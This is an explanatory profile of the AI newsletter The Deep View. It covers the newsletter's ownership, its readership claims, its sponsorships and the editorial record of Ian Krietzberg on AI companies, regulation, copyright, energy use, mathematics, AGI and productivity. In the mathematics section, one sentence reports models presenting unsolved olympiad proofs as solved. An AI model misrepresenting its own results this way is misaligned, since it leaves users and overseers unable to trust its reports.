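# The Deep View, a daily newsletter on the AI industry

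## What is The Deep View, who owns it, and how many people read it?

The Deep View is a free daily email newsletter about artificial intelligence, with a website and a podcast. It began in spring 2023, and advertising pays for it. Faris Kojok founded it and is its chief executive. It became known for scepticism under Ian Krietzberg, its editor-in-chief from about May 2024 to May 2025. This meant asking for evidence before repeating claims about AI, not opposing the technology. Jason Hiner, formerly of the technology site ZDNET, has been editor-in-chief since December 2025.

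### What a subscriber receives

The Deep View is a daily email meant to take five minutes to read. Its sign-up page promises to make people "smarter about AI" in that time and teach them to get more work done with it. In testimonials there, a director at the consultancy PwC describes bite-size news and tools that work as an index to fuller accounts elsewhere, and another reader values the interviews and commentary. Each issue has a headline, usually that of its main story. In the early months the headline often covered several stories. The one for 10 May 2023 listed items on drug development, drive-through restaurants and trouble for big technology firms. The Deep View also publishes bylined articles on its website, sorted by subjects including governance, hardware, policy and start-ups.

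Three terms come up constantly in this coverage. A large language model, or LLM, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next; ChatGPT runs on one. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a disputed term for AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. People disagree about when it will arrive and what would count as AGI. Hype means claims about what AI can do or earn that go beyond the evidence offered for them. Hype is the most important term here because The Deep View has long marketed itself as the cure for it.

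That was the pitch for the podcast, *The Deep View: Conversations*, which The Deep View launched on 18 September 2024 with Krietzberg as host. The first guest was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the claims made for LLMs. For the second episode, Krietzberg flew to Abu Dhabi to interview Eric Xing, president of a university devoted to AI. Later guests included an engineer who discussed the limits of self-driving cars and an ethicist from Santa Clara University. Most conversations ran 40 to 80 minutes. In early 2025 the show had six ratings on Apple's podcast directory. Few listeners leave ratings, so this is weak evidence of the audience's size, but it does not suggest a large one.

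The podcast continued after Krietzberg stopped hosting. By June 2026 it had reached episode 48, and Hiner and two reporters, Sabrina Ortiz and Nat Rubio-Licht, were taking turns as host. Guests around that time included Airbnb's chief technology officer, OpenAI's head of product design and a member of the technical staff at Google DeepMind.

### Founding and ownership

The Deep View states on its page for advertisers that it started in May 2023, but it probably started a little earlier. Its *Archive* lists an issue for Wednesday 3 May 2023, followed by one more page of older issues. A full page holds twelve issues, and the newsletter was then coming out on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. If it kept to that schedule from the beginning, the first issue came out in April, in the first week at the earliest.

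The Deep View had become a weekday newsletter by the first week of June 2024, when it published issues on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. This means the change came within the previous twelve months. It is unclear whether the change came with Krietzberg's arrival, though the dates are close.

The legal owner is Kolossus Media Inc., a Delaware corporation, according to The Deep View's *Privacy Policy* (2026). In its press release about Hiner's appointment, The Deep View calls Kojok "founder and CEO" and itself an "independent media company". No co-founder, investor or parent company is on public record, but there may be some, since Delaware does not make private companies publish their shareholders' names. The privacy policy mentions "corporate affiliates" without naming any, though the phrase is common in such documents and may mean nothing. The Deep View's claim to be independent may well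 be accurate, but readers cannot check who holds a stake in the business, or whether any of them also hold stakes in AI companies.

### How many people read it

The company has published many conflicting readership figures, which the table lists by date. The last row comes from Dupple's November 2026 description of The Deep View's offer to advertisers. Dupple sells advertising in competing newsletters.

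| Date | Figure | What it is supposed to count | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 450,000+ | people who read the newsletter | The Deep View, archive |
| Late 2025 | 550,000 | "total readers" | The Deep View, page for advertisers |
| December 2025 | 600,000+ | newsletter subscribers | The Deep View, press release |
| December 2025 | over 1 million | "subscribers and followers" | The Deep View, press release |
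| February 2026 | 650,000+ | people who read the newsletter | The Deep View, archive |
| Spring 2026 | 750,000+ | people who read the newsletter | The Deep View, home page |
| April 2026 | 452,618+ | people who read the daily email | The Deep View, sign-up page |
| August 2026 | 650,000+ | people who read the newsletter | The Deep View, archive |
| November 2026 | 750,000 | "total readers" | Dupple, citing the company |

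Much of the disagreement between the figures seems to come from pages that nobody updated. The figure of 452,618 looks like a real count from the mailing software, taken around the middle of 2025 and left on the sign-up page for most of a year while other pages were updated. It is probably just out of date, so it is weak evidence that the newer figures are false.

The highest figure may also be out of date. The home page claimed 750,000 readers in spring 2026, and the company still claimed 750,000 in November, when, as Dupple notes, it was also telling advertisers that it gained more than 50,000 subscribers a month. Eight months at that pace would add 400,000 subscribers. Another possible explanation is that about as many people leave the list as join it. The late-2025 page for advertisers raises the same difficulty by claiming growth of 10% a month, which over a year would have turned 550,000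 readers into more than 1.7 million.

It is also unclear what these numbers measure. A subscriber is an email address on the newsletter's list. One person may have two addresses on it, and another may have abandoned an address years ago or may delete every issue unread. "Readers" sounds stronger than "subscribers", but the company doesn't define it, and Dupple advises advertisers to ask for a breakdown before comparing the figure with anyone else's subscriber count. Dupple competes for those advertisers, but its advice is sound. The figure of a million "subscribers and followers" combines the mailing list with the newsletter's social media followers, so someone who subscribes and also follows it on two platforms can be counted three times.

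In late 2025, The Deep View also advertised a "total monthly footprint" of 10 million without explaining the figure. It may mostly count emails sent, since twenty issues a month to 550,000 addresses comes to 11 million deliveries. If so, it adds very little information beyond the size of the list.

An advertiser would rather know the open rate, the share of delivered emails that people open, than the number of subscribers. The Deep View doesn't give an open rate on the pages where it publishes its subscriber totals, though some competitors publish theirs. The Rundown AI, a larger AI newsletter business, reports in *Why Work With Us?* that subscribers open 51.7% of its emails on average and click on something in 2.5%, and that it cleans its lists every week. If The Deep View had the same open rate, a list of 750,000 would yield about 390,000 opens per issue. This is only an illustration, because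 The Deep View's actual rate is unknown. Open rates are also unreliable, because senders usually detect an open through a tiny image that loads with the message, and some email programs load images whether or not anyone looks at the message.

The Deep View publishes no outside audit of its figures, so they rest on the company's word. Its late-2025 page for advertisers does not inspire much confidence in them. Under the heading "Our numbers don't lie", the page described the newsletter as one of the largest and fastest-growing media companies in the world, when it claimed 550,000 readers. The Rundown AI, by comparison, claims 1.7 million subscribers for its AI newsletter alone. The page also carried endorsements from three readers, at Apple, PwC and Zillow, with identical wording. Most likely a designer used sample text and forgot to replace it.

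A mailing list of several hundred thousand addresses is believable for a free newsletter that has advertised for subscribers. The number of people who read each issue is unknown.

### Advertising, sponsored issues and conflicts of interest

The Deep View is free to subscribers and sells advertising. Advertisers can buy a place in a regular issue or a dedicated email campaign. An in-house studio writes articles and white papers for them and shoots video on location. Readers give their contact details to get the white papers. On the podcast, advertisers can have the host read a message or sponsor a full episode "with guests of your choice". The company does not publish its prices or revenue.

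Under its privacy policy, The Deep View shares visitors' email addresses, browsing activity and location data with advertising partners, and it acknowledges that some of this counts as selling personal information under Californian law. Retention.com, a data partner, can match website visitors with email or home addresses held elsewhere. The Deep View may then send marketing to people who never entered an address on a form. It has not disclosed whether it includes addresses found this way in its subscriber count.

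The Deep View also uses advertising to attract readers. The newsletter Smartr Daily ran a promotion for it labeled "In partnership with", which usually marks a paid placement. The promotion was aimed at decision-makers, with the pitch "Become An AI Expert In Just 5 Minutes" and a claim of 600,000 readers.

The advertising most relevant to the newsletter's journalism is the sponsored issue, a whole edition built around an advertiser's product. Many weekend issues appear to be of this kind. On Saturday 21 September 2024 subscribers received "Make beautiful presentations with Gamma", which The Deep View's *Archive* lists under the newsletter's own name in a fortnight when every other issue carried Krietzberg's. A piece about the software company Sana had gone out in the same way on Sunday 2 June. In November The Deep View sent an argument for hiring AI staff in Latin America, followed in January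 2025 by advice on attracting international talent. The practice seems to have continued after Krietzberg left. Saturday items between November 2025 and March 2026 include pieces on the coding agent Junie, the planning software Pigment and the dictation tool Wispr Flow.

A title, a day of the week and a byline do not prove that anyone paid for an issue. Not every weekend issue is of this kind, either: an interview with Marcus went out under Krietzberg's name on the Sunday after the Gamma issue. According to Dupple, The Deep View promises on its "about" page to label sponsorships as commercial content. The emails themselves may well do so, but the archive's lists do not. During Krietzberg's editorship the byline was at least a clue, but it no longer is, because by the summer of 2026 The Deep View was listing ordinary weekday issues under its own name as well.

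The Deep View has a conflict of interest because the companies it covers, AI companies, are also the ones with the most reason to advertise in it. An editor who knows that a company may buy next month's advertisements has a reason to criticize it less, or to run its product launch instead of a less flattering story. The clearest case is Google, whose products the newsletter regularly covers and whose cloud division, Google Cloud, sponsored the first two episodes of the podcast. A reader who saw the headline "Google's Nano Banana 2 solves a key AI flaw" on the home page in spring 2026 would reasonably want to know whether Google was buying advertising that month, but there is no easy way to find out and no evidence that it was.

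Sponsorship did not stop criticism in the one case where the two can be compared directly. The first episode that Google Cloud paid for was the interview with Marcus about the need to tame Silicon Valley. It covered the copyright problems of generative AI and the bursting of an AI bubble. One episode cannot show whether sponsors influence coverage, particularly because pressure from advertisers tends to keep stories from being commissioned at all. Letting a sponsor choose a podcast guest is also harder to defend than running an ordinary advertisement, because listeners would assume the editors had chosen the guest. The listings for the spring 2026 episodes with guests from OpenAI and Google name no sponsor, so those guests may have been purely editorial choices.

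Dupple reports two safeguards from the "about" page. The Deep View promises to label advertisements and reserves the right to decline any that conflict with its standards. Neither safeguard prevents the newsletter from taking money from a company and reporting on it in the same week, or requires the report to mention the connection. Other newsletters have stricter rules. Platformer's *Advertising Policy* rules out advertisements from any company the newsletter has written even one column about since 2020, and names Google, Meta and OpenAI among them. According to *Our advertising principles*, Understanding AI turns away sponsors it is likely to write about, such as Anthropic and Nvidia, and discloses the relationship if a current or recent sponsor appears in a story anyway.

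Platformer's rule would be expensive for The Deep View, which writes about AI every weekday and would soon have to turn away most of the companies likely to advertise in it. Following Understanding AI's practice of disclosure would only require adding a sentence to each story.

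## What did it say about AI companies, ethics and regulation under Ian Krietzberg?

Under Krietzberg, The Deep View argued that AI companies take the political positions that suit their business, that narrow laws against specific harms work better than broad ones, and that the damage AI already does deserves more attention than the damage it might do one day. He usually reported a document, an event or an interview first and gave his opinion in the closing paragraphs, so fact and opinion are fairly easy to separate in the articles. They are harder to separate in the headlines, some of which repeat a source's verdict.

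### Krietzberg's background and method

Before joining The Deep View, Krietzberg wrote for the financial news site TheStreet, the broadcaster CNBC and the local news site Patch. The earliest known issue with his signature is *OpenAI's Superalignment team implodes; safety research wasn't a priority*. It is undated, but it went out on a Monday and mentions that Colorado's governor had signed an AI law the previous Friday, which makes it 20 May 2024. He may have started earlier. His bylines continue into May 2025.

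In a March 2026 interview, after he had moved to the news company Puck, Krietzberg said he starts by asking, "Do we have evidence to support these claims?" (Roush, 2026, *Krietzberg on approaching the AI beat with skepticism*). If there is none, he said, the conversation can stop there. He often turns to academics who have studied the same questions for decades, and he doesn't use AI to draft articles or summarize documents. His description of his own method may be flattering, but the issues from 2024 and 2025 mostly fit it, because the long articles often rely on a named researcher or a published paper.

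The Deep View's early headlines also often listed several stories, but by June 2024 they usually covered one subject and often mentioned a critic, such as the security researcher who wanted Microsoft to "recall Recall", a Windows feature.

Krietzberg also published plenty of favorable coverage. Most later issues opened with an item called "AI for Good", on subjects such as air quality, hunger relief and meteor tracking. In April 2025 he wrote warmly about DolphinGemma, a Google model trained on decades of dolphin recordings to help researchers find patterns in them. Other headlines in The Deep View and its February 2025 listings were about a "major math breakthrough" at Google DeepMind and a report that generative AI improves physicians' performance.

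He seems to have checked these positive items less strictly than the claims he disliked. The dolphin story quoted Google and its research partner but no outside scientist. An item on the biotechnology firm CAMP4 relied on the company and one of its founders. According to another item, a model for predicting Alzheimer's disease was trained on the records of more than five million Alzheimer's patients from one university center. That is almost certainly a mistake, since it would include most of the Americans who have the disease.

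### AI companies and safety

The lead story on 20 May 2024 was about Jan Leike, who had just left OpenAI. Leike had co-led its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping humans in control of AI systems much more capable than they are. In a thread on social media, Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team. Krietzberg added that former employees were afraid to give their names to reporters because an agreement tied to their shares in the company barred them from criticizing it.

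The story summarized Leike's posts and other outlets' reporting. Krietzberg included a denial from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he had known about the agreement, but no answer from OpenAI to Leike's main complaint. The story ended with a reader poll that does not seem neutral: "Now we know what Jan saw ... Do you trust OpenAI?"

In the same issue, Krietzberg referred to "unfounded fears of a singularity", the idea that AI might improve itself until people lose control of it. The Superalignment team existed to prevent a danger close to this, so he was siding with the safety researchers against their employer without sharing their main worry. He explained in February 2025 that he doubted that AGI was near or that it threatened human survival, but he thought companies openly trying to build it should not be free to do so without oversight.

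Krietzberg made his most general argument about the companies on 2 May 2025 in *A reminder of the motivations that drive AI companies*, using a dispute over American limits on chip exports. The Biden administration had announced rules that sorted countries into three tiers and capped how many advanced American AI chips each could buy. Anthropic wanted the Trump administration to tighten the rules, spend more on enforcement and do more about smuggling. Nvidia, which sells the chips, dismissed the smuggling stories as "tall tales" and wanted American technology to spread faster.

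Krietzberg pointed out that Nvidia earned about as much from Singapore, China and Taiwan together as from the United States. Nvidia gains customers when there are more AI developers, whereas Anthropic would rather have fewer competitors. He concluded that business models "directly motivated" both companies' positions, and went further elsewhere in the article, writing that "it's always all about the money."

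Krietzberg's quotations and revenue comparison are reporting, and his conclusion is opinion. He showed that each company had a motive, but that does not mean the motive produced the position. Anthropic could sincerely believe what it said about national security and also profit from it. Knowing the motives also does not settle which company was right about smuggling. Krietzberg quoted both companies on export policy, but neither on the charge that they were arguing for their own profit.

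In the same issue, he also praised Pinterest for automatically labeling AI-generated images and letting users appeal incorrect labels.

### Regulation

Krietzberg covered the fight over SB 1047 in more detail than any other regulatory fight. The California bill was meant to hold technology companies accountable if their AI models caused "catastrophic" harm. Two headlines from August 2024 were *California’s controversial SB 1047 gets watered down* and *OpenAI whistleblowers like SB 1047*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

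The next day, in *California Gov. signs AI transparency bill*, Krietzberg called SB 1047 flawed and said he generally preferred targeted laws, but he credited it with challenging the "twisted incentives" of Silicon Valley. He also wrote that many of the opponents' talking points were "simply untrue", but didn't say which ones. In November he repeated the charge, naming Google, OpenAI and the investment firms a16z and Y Combinator among critics who had mostly misunderstood the bill. He again gave no example, so by his own test readers had little reason to accept the charge.

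The November issue, Krietzberg's *AIPI director on what comes after SB 1047 veto*, was an interview with Daniel Colson, who runs the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute. Colson had called the veto "reckless" and accused the industry of bad faith. He argued that regulation has to come early, because once a technology is established, many businesses have money at stake in keeping it as it is. Krietzberg presented the public as strongly in favor of the bill, but the polls he cited came from Colson's institute. The issue included no interview with the bill's opponents.

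Krietzberg gave Newsom's main reason for the veto, which was that the bill ignored whether a system was used in risky settings or for critical decisions. This objection is close to Krietzberg's own preference for targeted laws. He left out Newsom's warning, quoted in GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*, that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security".

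Colson thought it "beyond likely" that the bill would return, and a version of it did. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes the law as SB 1047's "weaker sequel".

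Krietzberg liked AB 2013, a targeted law that Newsom signed that same weekend. It gave developers until January 2026 to publish a summary of the data used to train their generative AI systems, including whether it contained copyrighted or personal material. Krietzberg expected this to make it "blatantly obvious" whose work the companies had used, which would help creators sue. He probably expected too much, since the law requires only a high-level summary, which a developer could write without listing individual works.

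On 26 February 2025, Krietzberg's *The misguided race to regulation* summarized an academic argument for the targeted approach, from a paper by Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech. Mueller argues that "artificial intelligence" is a label for many different software applications, all of which depend on the same computing devices, networks and data, so a government that wanted to govern AI as a whole would have to govern nearly everything in information technology. He thinks governments should instead address specific problems caused by specific applications, many of which, such as recommendation algorithms that keep people scrolling, are older than the current boom.

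The word "misguided" in the headline describes Mueller's view, which Krietzberg largely shared. He called it "impossible" to regulate the umbrella term "AI" and praised state laws against impersonating artists and against sexual harassment. He included nobody who disagreed, though such people were easy to find. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, consider how law might deal with AI as a technology as well as in its particular uses, because the risks are wide-ranging. Krietzberg also dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival because scientists don't agree on it. They don't, but that is a weak reason for ignoring a risk.

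The article is also somewhat at odds with what he wrote two weeks earlier about the international AI summit in Paris. In *Paris AI Summit*, Krietzberg complained that governments had given up on overseeing AI in order to compete over it. France and the European Union announced huge investments, and US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Sixty countries signed a closing statement that Krietzberg found vague, but the United States and Britain did not.

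The phrase "smoke and mirrors" in that issue's headline came from Seena Rejal, chief commercial officer of the AI start-up NetMind. Rejal meant that companies were using the promise of AGI to attract investment and keep regulation away. Krietzberg concluded that the effect of the global summits had been "nonexistent" and that people would have to put their hopes in individual countries and states.

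*France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, supports much of this account. It describes a summit full of "power plays" and reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI's dangers, urged countries not to sign the statement. But eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade, published an argument that the summit had succeeded because it moved the debate from distant risks toward innovation and the public good. Krietzberg quoted an admirer of Vance's speech but nobody who defended the summit itself.

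Krietzberg never quite reconciled the two February articles. A rule for any company trying to build AGI would be broader than a law against deepfakes, and it would need a general definition of AI, which Mueller thinks nobody can write. The articles would be consistent if Krietzberg meant that governments should oversee a few companies rather than a whole technology, as he may have, but he didn't explain how.

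### Data workers and copyright

On 3 June 2024 The Deep View's main story, *The workers that make AI tick accuse U.S. big tech giants*, reported on a letter to President Joe Biden from 97 workers in Kenya. They worked for Meta, OpenAI and Scale AI, labeling the data that AI models learn from or checking content for harmful material. They described watching murders, beheadings and child abuse, often for more than eight hours a day and for less than $2 an hour. Many said they had post-traumatic stress disorder, and they accused companies of breaking up unions.

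The workers used the phrase "modern-day slavery", and the headline attributed it to them. Krietzberg explained why models need human labelers but added little opinion of his own. He sought comment from OpenAI, which did not respond, and Meta, which declined. He did not mention contacting Scale AI. His only evidence was the letter, with no pay records or interviews, so the issue established what the workers alleged but not how common the conditions were. In the letter, the workers also said they wanted to keep the jobs, "but not jobs at any cost".

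Krietzberg argued more in his own voice about copyright. In April 2025 the head of the TED conference showed Altman a Charlie Brown cartoon that ChatGPT had made and said it looked like theft. When the audience applauded, Altman told them they could clap all they wanted, and said that people have always taken inspiration from one another and that creative work needs a new economic model. Krietzberg's headline, *Sam Altman’s copyright defense is that GenAI is basically human*, makes Altman's argument sound cruder than it was.

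Krietzberg replied by citing interviews he had done in 2023 with researchers in creativity, psychology and AI. They told him that human creativity often comes from random brain activity and that artists express inner experiences. He argued that generative models have no such experiences and struggle to go beyond their training data. He also rejected the claim that AI makes art more democratic. He wrote that pencils and the printing press had done that, while AI lets people skip making the art and pay a few large companies for a subscription.

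These may be good reasons to value human art, but they don't settle the legal question. The companies' defense is fair use, an American rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Krietzberg stated this defense, called it "murky at best" and noted that the lawsuits were unresolved, but he did not give the strongest case for it. The law review article *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* argues that training is highly "transformative", meaning that it puts the copied works to a new purpose. On that view, a court can accept the training and still hold a developer liable for an output that closely resembles a protected work. The Charlie Brown picture might therefore infringe copyright even if the training did not.

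Krietzberg's economic argument is more relevant to the law. He warned that endless cheap content would push out people who earn a living from creative work. The US Copyright Office later endorsed a similar idea, called market dilution, in a draft report on AI training. The law review article criticizes the theory as new and untested, because it would count AI-made works as harmful merely for competing in the same genre.

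### Water and electricity

Two issues in April 2025 dealt with the environment. Krietzberg's *Big Tech hyperscalers are building data centers in water-scarce locations* drew mainly on SourceMaterial's *Big Tech’s data centre push will take water* (2025), an investigation published with The Guardian. It found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google ran 38 data centers in places already short of water and were developing another 24. Krietzberg added figures from Microsoft's and Google's environmental reports. He also quoted Shaolei Ren, a researcher who had been on his podcast, who explained that most of the water from a shower goes into the sewer and can be reused, whereas water that cools a data center evaporates and may come down somewhere else.

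Some of the numbers needed more context. Krietzberg reported that Microsoft took about 5.3 billion liters from water-stressed areas in a year, and compared this with the 310 liters an average American uses in a day. Over a year, Microsoft's figure equals the use of about 47,000 Americans. The 700,000 liters that evaporated in training GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, equal the yearly use of about six. Amounts like these are small for a country but can matter a great deal to one dry district, which was Krietzberg's main point. He quoted a farmer in northern Spain, where Amazon plans new data centers, and called for regulation that would push companies to use less water. The issue did not include a response to the investigation from any of the three companies.

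Five days later, Krietzberg covered a report by the International Monetary Fund in *When the glitter of an economic boom clashes with the environment*. The IMF estimated that AI-related electricity use could reach 1,500 terawatt-hours by 2030, about as much as India uses. This could add 1.7 billion tons of greenhouse gases between 2025 and 2030. The IMF put the cost to society at $50.7 billion to $66.3 billion, or at most 1.7% of the economic growth it expected from AI, and judged the growth well worth it. Krietzberg reported this fairly and included the IMF's warning that AI might make inequality worse.

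He saw no "clear, rigorous evidence" that the benefits would exceed the costs. He suspected that the IMF had left out storms, fires and floods, but admitted that he didn't know how it had calculated the figure. The IMF's numbers work out to $30 to $39 per ton of emissions. That may be too low, but it would have to be about sixty times higher to cancel out the predicted growth.

Krietzberg's doubt about the growth was the better objection. He noted that the IMF explained little about how AI would produce that growth, beyond expansion in the technology sector. If the growth forecast is badly wrong, the comparison fails whatever price one puts on a ton of carbon. He ended the issue by saying that climate change was the only existential threat he worried about, and that it had "little to do with AI".

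## How have its doubts about AI's abilities and economic value held up?

The Deep View's doubts about AI's economic value have held up better than its doubts about AI's abilities. It was right that OpenAI was losing about $5 billion a year, and studies still conflict on whether AI makes workers more productive. But Krietzberg sometimes treated the failures of 2024 and early 2025 as permanent limits of LLMs, and he expected investors to lose patience much sooner than they have. The judgments below can be checked against later events, and several come from headlines, which tend to be bolder than the articles. They are not a random sample of his work, so they don't show how often he was right.

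### Mathematics

On 29 July 2024, in *Google DeepMind achieves major math breakthrough*, Krietzberg reported that two Google systems had reached silver-medal standard on that year's International Math Olympiad, a contest for school students, by solving four of the six problems. One system, AlphaProof, worked in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. An LLM translated problems into Lean, and AlphaProof trained by trying to prove or disprove millions of them.

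Krietzberg handled this result carefully, though at one point he confused AlphaProof with AlphaFold, Google's protein model. He cited the mathematician Timothy Gowers, whose main reservation was that the systems needed up to three days for some problems, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. He also quoted researchers who complained that Google had given no technical details.

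Eight weeks later he published *Why LLMs struggle with math*, about research at the Abu Dhabi university whose president he interviewed for the podcast. The researchers gave open-source LLMs difficult word problems. The models seldom solved problems that were long and hard to read or that needed real-world knowledge, and they had particular trouble with problems that called for many different operations. Krietzberg didn't name the models or give their scores. He wrote that the study showed limits of the LLMs behind "popular chatbots", but ChatGPT did not run on an open-source model.

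Other evidence at the time supported the claim. In the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* (2024), the computer scientist Yuntian Deng explained that even o1, OpenAI's newest model, struggled to multiply large numbers. But o1 also suggested that models were improving. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to make it reason in a more focused way, and Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* described it as "head and shoulders above every other LLM". That article appeared in September 2024, the same month as Krietzberg's, which did not mention o1.

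Krietzberg made a broader claim on 2 April 2025, in *OpenAI raises record $40 billion*, when he called the result of a study "a fundamental flaw of LLMs". Researchers in Zurich and Sofia had given six leading models the problems from that year's USA Math Olympiad, which require full proofs. Two experts graded each of the 150 solutions and gave none full marks. The best model averaged about 2 points out of 42, and all the models consistently presented the problems as solved. Krietzberg noted that the study had not yet been peer reviewed.

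Less than four months later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. Vatter writes in *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs* that both solved five problems and failed the hardest one, which almost every human contestant also failed. By November 2025, Willison noted, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model of the same standard that anyone could download.

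In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their models answer ten research questions in mathematics, which mathematicians had chosen because the answers were unlikely to be in the training data. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, under which a map that passes a certain test never sends different inputs to the same output. According to Fortune (2026), his map passes the test but sends three different inputs to the same output.

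In September, 10,000 AI agents directed by mathematicians at OpenAI found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A singularity is a point where the equations break down. *Transformation* (Kakaes) describes the finding as the solution to one of the six remaining Millennium Prize problems, though mathematicians dispute who deserves the credit. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge announced the same day that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers.

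Krietzberg's September 2024 headline was accurate about the models the researchers tested, but it is now out of date as a claim about what LLMs can do. The April 2025 claim of a "fundamental flaw" is also out of date.

One part of the April warning still partly holds. The researchers had concluded that nobody should trust a model's mathematics "without rigorous human validation", and mathematicians did not accept Claude's Riemann proof without checks either. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, with no readable paper. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, explains that several independent programs checked the code. Human experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. People also guided the work. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked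 in Lean*, cites an account of months of expert direction and points out that the checks establish the result without explaining it. Krietzberg's July 2024 article, which described Lean, therefore anticipated these developments better than the more sceptical one in September.

### Artificial general intelligence

On 29 May 2024, Krietzberg wrote in The Deep View's *What even is AGI, anyway?* that scientists do not agree on what AGI is. This has held up. Bergmann and Downie's IBM explainer, *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (2024, updated July 2026), still reports no academic consensus. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) traces the disagreement to conflicting values, which suggests that more research may not end it.

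Krietzberg also wrote that there was "no evidence" that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would ever be possible. Many researchers had told him the same about AGI. These claims were too vague to test, because it is hard to say what would count as evidence for AGI if nobody can define it. They are harder to defend now. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reports that some people wonder whether the Riemann proof marks the beginning of superintelligence. But AGI is supposed to cover most intellectual tasks, and mathematics is unusual because a computer can check the answers.

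The article's most definite claim, that LLMs would not lead to AGI, came from Marcus and two other AI researchers, Grady Booch and Yann LeCun. It remains unsettled, and if someone builds AGI by combining an LLM with other software, such as a proof checker, both sides may say they were right. Krietzberg's own description of LLMs as "great at perpetuating the illusion of intelligence" has aged badly, because a new proof is a real result whether or not the model that produced it understands anything.

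### AI as a "normal technology"

Krietzberg drew on a stronger argument, from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *A description, prediction and prescription* on 21 April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and computers and expect it to take decades to spread, partly because complex systems are hard to test for safety. Insurers, for example, still predict risk with statistical methods that are decades old. On this view, AI methods may improve suddenly, but "sudden economic impacts are implausible".

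Krietzberg agreed, and he addressed the objection that people had taken up generative AI very quickly. About 40% of American adults had used it within two years of ChatGPT's release, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. He replied that ChatGPT is free, whereas Apple's first computer cost about $3,700 in today's money.

The proofs of 2026 do not refute this argument, because it separates what AI can do from how fast the economy changes. A Danish study of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, listed in the University of Rochester's *AI Use in the Workplace*, found that chatbots had only small effects on the labor market. This finding fits the argument but does not test the forecast, because the study used surveys from late 2023 and 2024, before Krietzberg's article.

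Nineteen months is too short to test a forecast about decades, so the thesis remains unsettled. Krietzberg also made his version nearly impossible to refute by writing that AI would transform society "slowly and over time. Then all at once." In a later guide on their site, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the word "normal" may have misled readers and that they had not meant to trivialize the work of adapting to AI.

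### Productivity at work

The headline on 26 July 2024 was *Study: Generative AI is making workers less productive*. For the study, Upwork, which runs a marketplace for freelancers, surveyed 2,500 executives, employees and freelancers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Of the executives, 96% expected AI to make their companies more productive, but only 26% had a training program for it. Nearly 80% of workers said AI had added to their workload, and nearly half of employees had no idea how to achieve the gains their employers expected. Workers said they were spending more time checking AI's output or learning to use the tools.

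Upwork collected opinions and did not measure output. A worker can have more to do and also get more done, so the headline went beyond the evidence. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *The C-suite is fawning over AI*, covered the same survey under a headline that attributed the claim to workers. Krietzberg also seems to have misread a figure. He wrote that nearly half of the leaders were requiring or encouraging AI use, but TechSpot reported that 39% were requiring it and another 46% were encouraging it, a total of 85%.

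In a reader poll The Deep View published the following Monday, more than half of respondents disagreed with the headline, saying AI had made them "way more productive" at work. About a third said it had made them less productive. People who answer polls in an AI newsletter are not typical workers, but Upwork's evidence was also self-reported.

Studies that measured output have had mixed results. In July 2024, Microsoft, which sells AI tools, reported on what it believed was the largest randomized trial of generative AI in organizations. It concluded that the tools were already helping workers, though the effect varied by role. In a trial that the research group METR ran on early-2025 tools, software developers expected AI to make them 24% faster but, according to Fortune, took 19% longer. METR called this a snapshot of one setting in a summary on the University of Rochester's list.

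Later research may explain why Upwork's respondents felt busier. Tom's Hardware describes a study in which workers finished some tasks faster with AI and then took on more. Simple counts of output also miss the work of repairing what colleagues made with AI. 404 Media's *AI 'Workslop' Is Killing Productivity and Making Workers Miserable*, based on a survey of 1,150 workers, describes people fixing work that looked finished but was of little use.

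The claim that AI makes workers less productive was unproven in 2024 and is still unsettled, partly because the effect seems to depend on the job and the tools.

### Google and SearchGPT

On 2 August 2024 Krietzberg published *Exclusive interview: SearchGPT won't break Google's dominance*, about OpenAI's prototype search engine. The forecast came from Jim Yu, founder of BrightEdge, a company that works on how websites rank in search results. Yu said that Google still accounted for more than 90% of the visits that search engines send to websites, even though Perplexity, an AI search start-up, had grown by 30% in a month. He thought users' habits and Google's range of features would protect it. He also expected AI search to win some uses, such as planning a trip, and thought SearchGPT looked good, but the headline mentioned neither view. Krietzberg interviewed nobody else for the story, but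 other search specialists told VentureBeat that Google would survive.

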